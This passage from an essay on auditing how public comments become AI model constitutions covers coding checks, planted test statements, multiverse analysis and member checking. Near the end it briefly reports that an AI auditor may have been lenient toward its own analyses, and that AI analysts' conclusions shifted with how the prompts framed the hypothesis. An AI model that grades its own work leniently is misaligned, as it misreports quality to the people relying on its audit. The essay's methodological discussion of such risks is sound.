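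Bertaglia and colleagues searched for each quotation in its source paragraph, allowing for small differences, and found 99.1% of them. The model may have invented some of the remaining quotations, which number about 190. A match proves only that someone wrote those words. A model could classify the comment about the pills under honesty, quote "It should tell him straight" and pass this check without recording the complaint about warnings.

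A model's omissions are harder to detect. The project's website shows topics for 4,187 submissions, so about 135 have none. A person could read those in an afternoon, but this wouldn't reveal topics missing from the other submissions. Bertaglia and colleagues show that a team can trace thousands of comments, but they leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work, so the project hasn't yet shown that the labels are right.

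The two developers released different parts of such a record. Huang and colleagues published the anonymized statements and votes, the code they used to create the constitution, and their table of merges. They mainly left out the reasons for each removal and the sources of the principle on diversity. OpenAI released its participants' input and described its methods, but its account doesn't connect individual explanations to sentences in the Model Spec. Much of that connection was made in internal reviews. A company may have good reasons to keep those discussions private, but it could still publish each proposal with the evidence for it and the decision.

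### Disclosure standards and the duty to respond

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June 2026, already sets detailed disclosure rules for survey researchers. When they release results, they must give the exact questions, any instructions to moderators or chatbots, and any data exclusions. They must also state whether people, software or AI coded the answers. If people did, the researchers must report the number of coders and any reliability estimates. If AI processed the data, they must report which tasks it performed and how people checked its work.

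Researchers have 30 days to answer requests for other details, such as how they screened participants and trained coders. AAPOR also expects them to provide access to a de-identified dataset, though they may hold it back for up to a year.

The Anthropic exercise took place before this version of the AAPOR code but would meet much of it. Huang and colleagues published the instructions, the seed statements and the number of people who did the merging, but no reliability figures. Even full compliance would leave a gap, because AAPOR wrote the code for research that reports opinions and included no specific item on merging or rewording them.

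US agencies must do more than disclose. Courts have interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act to require an agency that invites comments on a proposed regulation to respond to the significant ones. They have generally considered a comment significant if it raises a relevant point that, if accepted, would call for a change in the rule. A single person can raise such a point. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered one concern.

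AI developers have no such duty, but they could voluntarily adopt a version of it. After merging similar points, a developer would list each one that didn't become a principle and give a reason, such as "the opinion groups disagreed" or "training can't change this". For an exercise like Anthropic's, this might mean one or two hundred short replies. Answering each point would protect rare requests better than publishing the data would, because someone at the company would have to read and respond to every one. The developer would still decide which points are distinct, and no court would review a dismissive reply.

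### Recoding a sample

Two people from outside the original team should use the codebook to recode some of the comments without seeing the codes the team assigned. They should not compare notes until both have finished. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* argues that coding in groups can discourage dissent because of power imbalances and pressure to agree. The coders' backgrounds may matter too, since Ortloff et al. (2023) found differences between student coders and researchers.

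The sample needs randomly chosen comments, to estimate how reliable the coding is overall, and extra comments from rare categories. The team should report reliability separately for each category, for example as the chance that one coder assigns a comment to that category when the other does.

Suppose the original coders put 30 of 1,000 comments under "fewer warnings". The recoders can read all 30 to see how many don't belong. Finding comments that were wrongly left out is harder. If the recoders read a random 200 of the other 970 and find two that belong in the category, the best estimate is that the original coders missed about 10. But the 95% interval runs from 2 to about 35, so the category's true size could be more than double the reported size.

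A targeted search narrows the range. Suppose software searches the 970 comments and finds 80 that mention warnings, disclaimers or doctors. The recoders read all 80 and find nine that belong in the category. They then read a random 200 of the remaining 890 and find none. With 95% confidence, no more than about 13 of those 890 belong, so the original coders missed between 9 and about 22. Each recoder has read 310 comments, which takes about five hours at a minute a comment.

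Since recoders can agree perfectly on a poor codebook, they should also note any comment that the categories don't describe well.

### Planting test statements

Nobody has a complete list of the ideas in a set of real comments, so nobody can say what share the process lost. An auditor can get around this by adding statements whose meaning is known, much as chemists test a laboratory method by adding a measured amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much the method detects. Neither developer has described such a test.

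The auditor adds the planted statements to a copy of the comments to keep invented opinions out of the real data. The team then runs its usual process on the copy. A planted statement survives if a reader who doesn't know what the auditor planted can find the idea, with its meaning intact, among the statements that would go to a vote. The test stops there because no participant voted on the planted statements, so it measures accidental loss, not rejection by the public.

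Recall is the share of known ideas that the process keeps. If 51 of 60 planted statements survive, recall is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 92%. Recall for rare ideas may be lower than this overall figure. Suppose half of the 60 statements express common ideas and half express rare ones, and that 29 of the common ones survive but only 22 of the rare ones. Recall for rare ideas is then 73%, with an interval of about 56% to 86%.

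The record shows where each of the nine statements was lost. If moderators rejected two, coders misread one, and merging lost six of the 57 that reached it, then merging needs the most attention.

The planted statements should include the kinds of comment that earlier steps tend to handle badly:

- two requests in one comment
- pairs of opposites, such as more medical warnings and fewer
- sarcasm, spelling mistakes and long personal stories
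- ideas that the codebook doesn't cover
- requests that a moderator might wrongly consider off topic

Before running the test, the auditor should check that no participant has already raised any of the planted ideas. Otherwise an idea could reach the final list even if the process dropped the planted version. The auditor should also avoid writing many versions of a few ideas. Twenty ideas in three versions each make 60 statements, but if the process loses one version, it will probably lose the other two as well, so an interval calculated as if the 60 statements were independent will be too narrow.

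An auditor's test statements may be clearer than real comments, which would make recall look too high. To avoid this, the auditor can give an idea to each of several people who took no part in the exercise and ask them to put it in their own words. Human moderators may also be more careful if they know about the test, so the auditor can tell them that one will take place but not when.

### Results from many analysts

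Even if a process loses no ideas by accident, it can still reflect the habits of the team that ran it. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) note that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Several large studies have measured how much such choices matter by giving the same data to many people.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), 29 teams tested whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

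Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive one, and slightly more than half no significant effect. The researchers identified 107 common decisions the teams had made, but these explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. After they also considered the analysts' expertise and beliefs, 95.2% was still unexplained.

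Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the teams could use different measures of immigration and six measures of support, on subjects from pensions to housing. The criticism is fair, since immigration might affect views on housing and pensions differently. But public-input exercises have the same problem, since two teams may both set out to record "what the public wants" and mean different things by it.

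A broader study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), is more reassuring. In it, at least five people reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. Whether a value belongs in a constitution is more like a conclusion than a precise number, so the 74% may be the better guide. Still, none of these studies involved writing principles, so they show that variation between analysts is common but not how large it would be when turning public input into principles.

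### Thirty-six constitutions from the same comments

Few developers could recruit 73 teams. The red card researchers recommend a multiverse analysis to people who can't, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). Raw data can be turned into many different datasets, depending on what researchers exclude and how they code the rest, so the paper proposed analyzing all the reasonable versions.

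*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage process in which researchers list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for every remaining combination. In one of the paper's examples, six decisions gave 144 combinations. All the estimates pointed in the same direction as the original study's, but some were too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero.

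The method could be adapted to constitutions. Suppose a team considers these options:

- three ways of coding: one category per comment, several categories assigned by people, or several assigned by a language model
- three thresholds for merging similar statements: strict, medium or loose
- two selection rules: group-aware consensus or overall support
- two styles of wording: close to the participants' own words, or more general

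This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 constitutions, but producing them takes far less work than 36 complete runs because they share earlier steps. The team codes the comments three times, merges each coding at three thresholds to get nine lists, applies two selection rules to each list to get 18, and words each of those in two ways. If participants voted on the original statements, the team also needs a rule for scoring merged ones, such as averaging the scores of the statements that were combined.

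A reader who doesn't know how each version was made marks which values it contains. A value's survival rate is the share of constitutions that include it. The results might be:

| Value | Constitutions that include it | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Balance on political questions | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| Fewer routine medical warnings | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| More jokes | 0 of 36 | 0% |

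The team could say with some confidence that the principle of admitting uncertainty doesn't depend on these choices. But a survival rate of 22% doesn't mean there is a 22% chance that the public wants fewer warnings. The 36 versions aren't a random sample, and adding a third selection rule would change the rate.

#### Which step made the difference

Suppose the eight constitutions with fewer warnings are those in which coders could assign several categories, merging was strict or medium, and selection was based on overall support, and that wording made no difference. The team measures the effect of a step by comparing constitutions that differ only in that step.

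| Step | Constitutions with the value, by option | Comparisons in which the step matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | One category: 0 of 12. Several, by people: 4 of 12. Several, by a model: 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Merging | Strict: 4 of 12. Medium: 4 of 12. Loose: 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Selection | Consensus: 0 of 18. Overall support: 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Wording | Close: 4 of 18. General: 4 of 18 | 0 of 18 (0%) |

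The three steps other than selection can be combined in 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways. Each combination gives a pair of constitutions that differ only in the selection rule. In eight of the 18 pairs, one constitution includes the value and the other doesn't. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) develops this kind of comparison into a general framework called DECIDE.

Sobol' indices, which *Pinpointing Pivot Points* treats as a special case of its framework, divide the variation among the steps and their interactions. If each constitution scores 1 for including the value and 0 for leaving it out, the total variance is 8/36 × 28/36 = 0.173. The average score is 0 under the consensus rule and 8/18 under overall support, and the variance of those two averages is 0.049. Selection alone therefore accounts for 0.049 / 0.173, or 29%, of the variance. Coding and merging each account for 14%, and wording accounts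 for none. The remaining 43% comes from interactions, where the effect of one step depends on the choices made in others.

The main reason to run all the combinations is that the choices can interact. Suppose the team's constitution used one category per comment, loose merging and the consensus rule. Changing any one of these choices alone would still leave the value out, so the team might conclude that none of them mattered, even though changing all three would bring it in.

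#### Choosing the versions

A team can manipulate the analysis by including only options that support its constitution. Linde and colleagues recommend registering the important combinations in advance. For projects with limited resources, they favor a "mini-multiverse" that covers only the most important decisions. They also recommend reporting combinations that fail to run. For a constitution, these could include combinations whose merging threshold puts nearly every comment in one group.

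A developer could use language models to generate hundreds of defensible constitutions and publish the one it liked best. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) demonstrates a similar problem in data analysis. Four models ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets under different instructions, and an AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions strongly encouraged the model to find support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Bertran and colleagues recommend disclosing all the prompts and reporting the whole range of results.

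A multiverse also covers only the choices its creators think of. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models in which 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variation, far more than the identified decisions explained among the real teams. The real analysts evidently differed in many ways that the simulation didn't capture. If the budget allows, a second team should therefore write its own constitution from the raw comments, without seeing the original team's codebook.

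Only a training experiment can show whether the differences between versions would affect a trained model.

### Returning the draft to participants

The last step is to ask participants whether the principles match what they meant, which qualitative researchers call member checking. OpenAI skipped this step for its final proposals.

In a simple version, each person sees their original comment next to the principle based on it. They say whether the principle matches what they meant, with options for "something is missing" and "the meaning has changed", and whether they would want a model to follow it. These questions need to be separate because people may recognize their idea but no longer support it, or approve of a principle that has little to do with their comment.

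The sample should include people whose comments led to no principle. They can check the reason for leaving their comment out, though they can't say whether a principle is accurate. If the team rejected a comment as a duplicate, the writer can say whether the other statement makes the same point. If it lost a vote, the writer can check the wording that participants voted on. The writer of the comment about the pills would belong in both groups, since the principles kept the point about candor but left out the complaint about warnings.

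People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so a high approval rate may mean little. The team can measure this tendency by showing some participants a decoy, a principle based on someone else's comment about a different subject. Suppose 85 of 100 people say the real principle expresses what they meant, but 55 of another 100 say the same about a decoy. The difference of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, is decent evidence that people recognize their own ideas, but much weaker evidence than the 85% appears to be on its own.

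Examples also help with vague principles. The team can show the participant two answers to a realistic question, ask which one they prefer, and check whether that answer fits the principle better than the other. For a principle about honest medical answers, one answer might include a sentence about its uncertainty and the other a page of warnings.

Some people won't reply, and those whose views the team dropped may be especially likely to ignore the invitation. The team should report response rates separately for people with and without a comment in the constitution. Some who do reply may have changed their minds since the exercise. The team also has to ask participants at the start for permission to contact them again, because it may be impossible to reach them later.

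### Cost, privacy, gaming and independence

Beyond a few hundred participants, money is usually better spent on audits than on recruiting more people, since more comments don't correct consistent mistakes in coding or merging. Paying 300 people $15 an hour for ten minutes each costs $750, which is small compared with the cost of training a model. Staff time is the larger expense, especially for the multiverse analysis.

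Privacy is a more difficult problem because a complete record contains everything people wrote. A comment about a father's pills identifies nobody, but it might if it also names a rare disease and a small town. In a summary of its new rules, AAPOR (2026) warns that AI can increase the risk of re-identification even in de-identified data. Huang and colleagues collected no names and kept demographic information out of their analysis. This reduced the risk but also prevented them from checking whether moderation removed more comments from some groups than from others.

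One compromise is to give auditors the full record under a confidentiality agreement and publish an edited version. The public version can link each comment to its principle without linking all of one person's comments and votes, which together might identify that person. Outsiders then have to trust the auditors about the material left out.

Participants and developers can both game the process. An advocacy group that knows the selection rule could coordinate its statements and votes, although this is harder when the organizers recruit participants individually. A developer could write easy test statements or rerun the analysis until the results look good. The developer can help reduce both risks by registering the plan before anyone sees the results, and should also publish the tests it failed.

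It is less clear who should audit the process. The original team knows the material best but would bring the same blind spots to the audit. An outside firm is more independent, unless it depends on the developer for future work. AI auditors are cheap, but they raise similar concerns. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor and rejected 18% of its own analyses, compared with 26% to 48% of those from the other three models. Its analyses may have been better, but the figures can't rule out that it was lenient toward them.

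It makes sense for the developer to keep the record, for outsiders to recode comments and write the test statements, and for participants to judge the meaning of principles. The outsiders need the right to publish their findings without the developer's approval. The American Association for Public Opinion Research can investigate complaints under its code, and courts can send a regulation back to an agency. No comparable body oversees how an AI developer interprets public comments, so until one exists, an audit's main effect will come from publicity.

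### A minimum version for a small team

A team of two or three people with about 500 comments could do a useful audit in roughly a week:

1. Keep a spreadsheet with one row per comment. Record the original text, every change, and either the resulting principle or the reason there isn't one. Save all prompts and model outputs.
2. Have someone from outside the team recode 100 random comments, everything under "other" and everything in the rarest categories. Report agreement for each category.
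3. Plant 20 statements in a copy of the data. If 17 survive, recall is again 85%, but the 95% interval is about 64% to 95%, so the test can detect only serious problems.
4. Produce four constitutions from two merging thresholds and two selection rules. List the values that don't appear in all four.
5. Show the draft to 30 participants, including at least ten whose comments led to no principle. Treat their answers as a way to find mistakes, since 30 people are too few for a precise approval rate.

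If there isn't time for all five, the spreadsheet should come first. A team can recode comments or test other merging rules months later from stored data, but it can't reliably reconstruct why someone deleted a comment.
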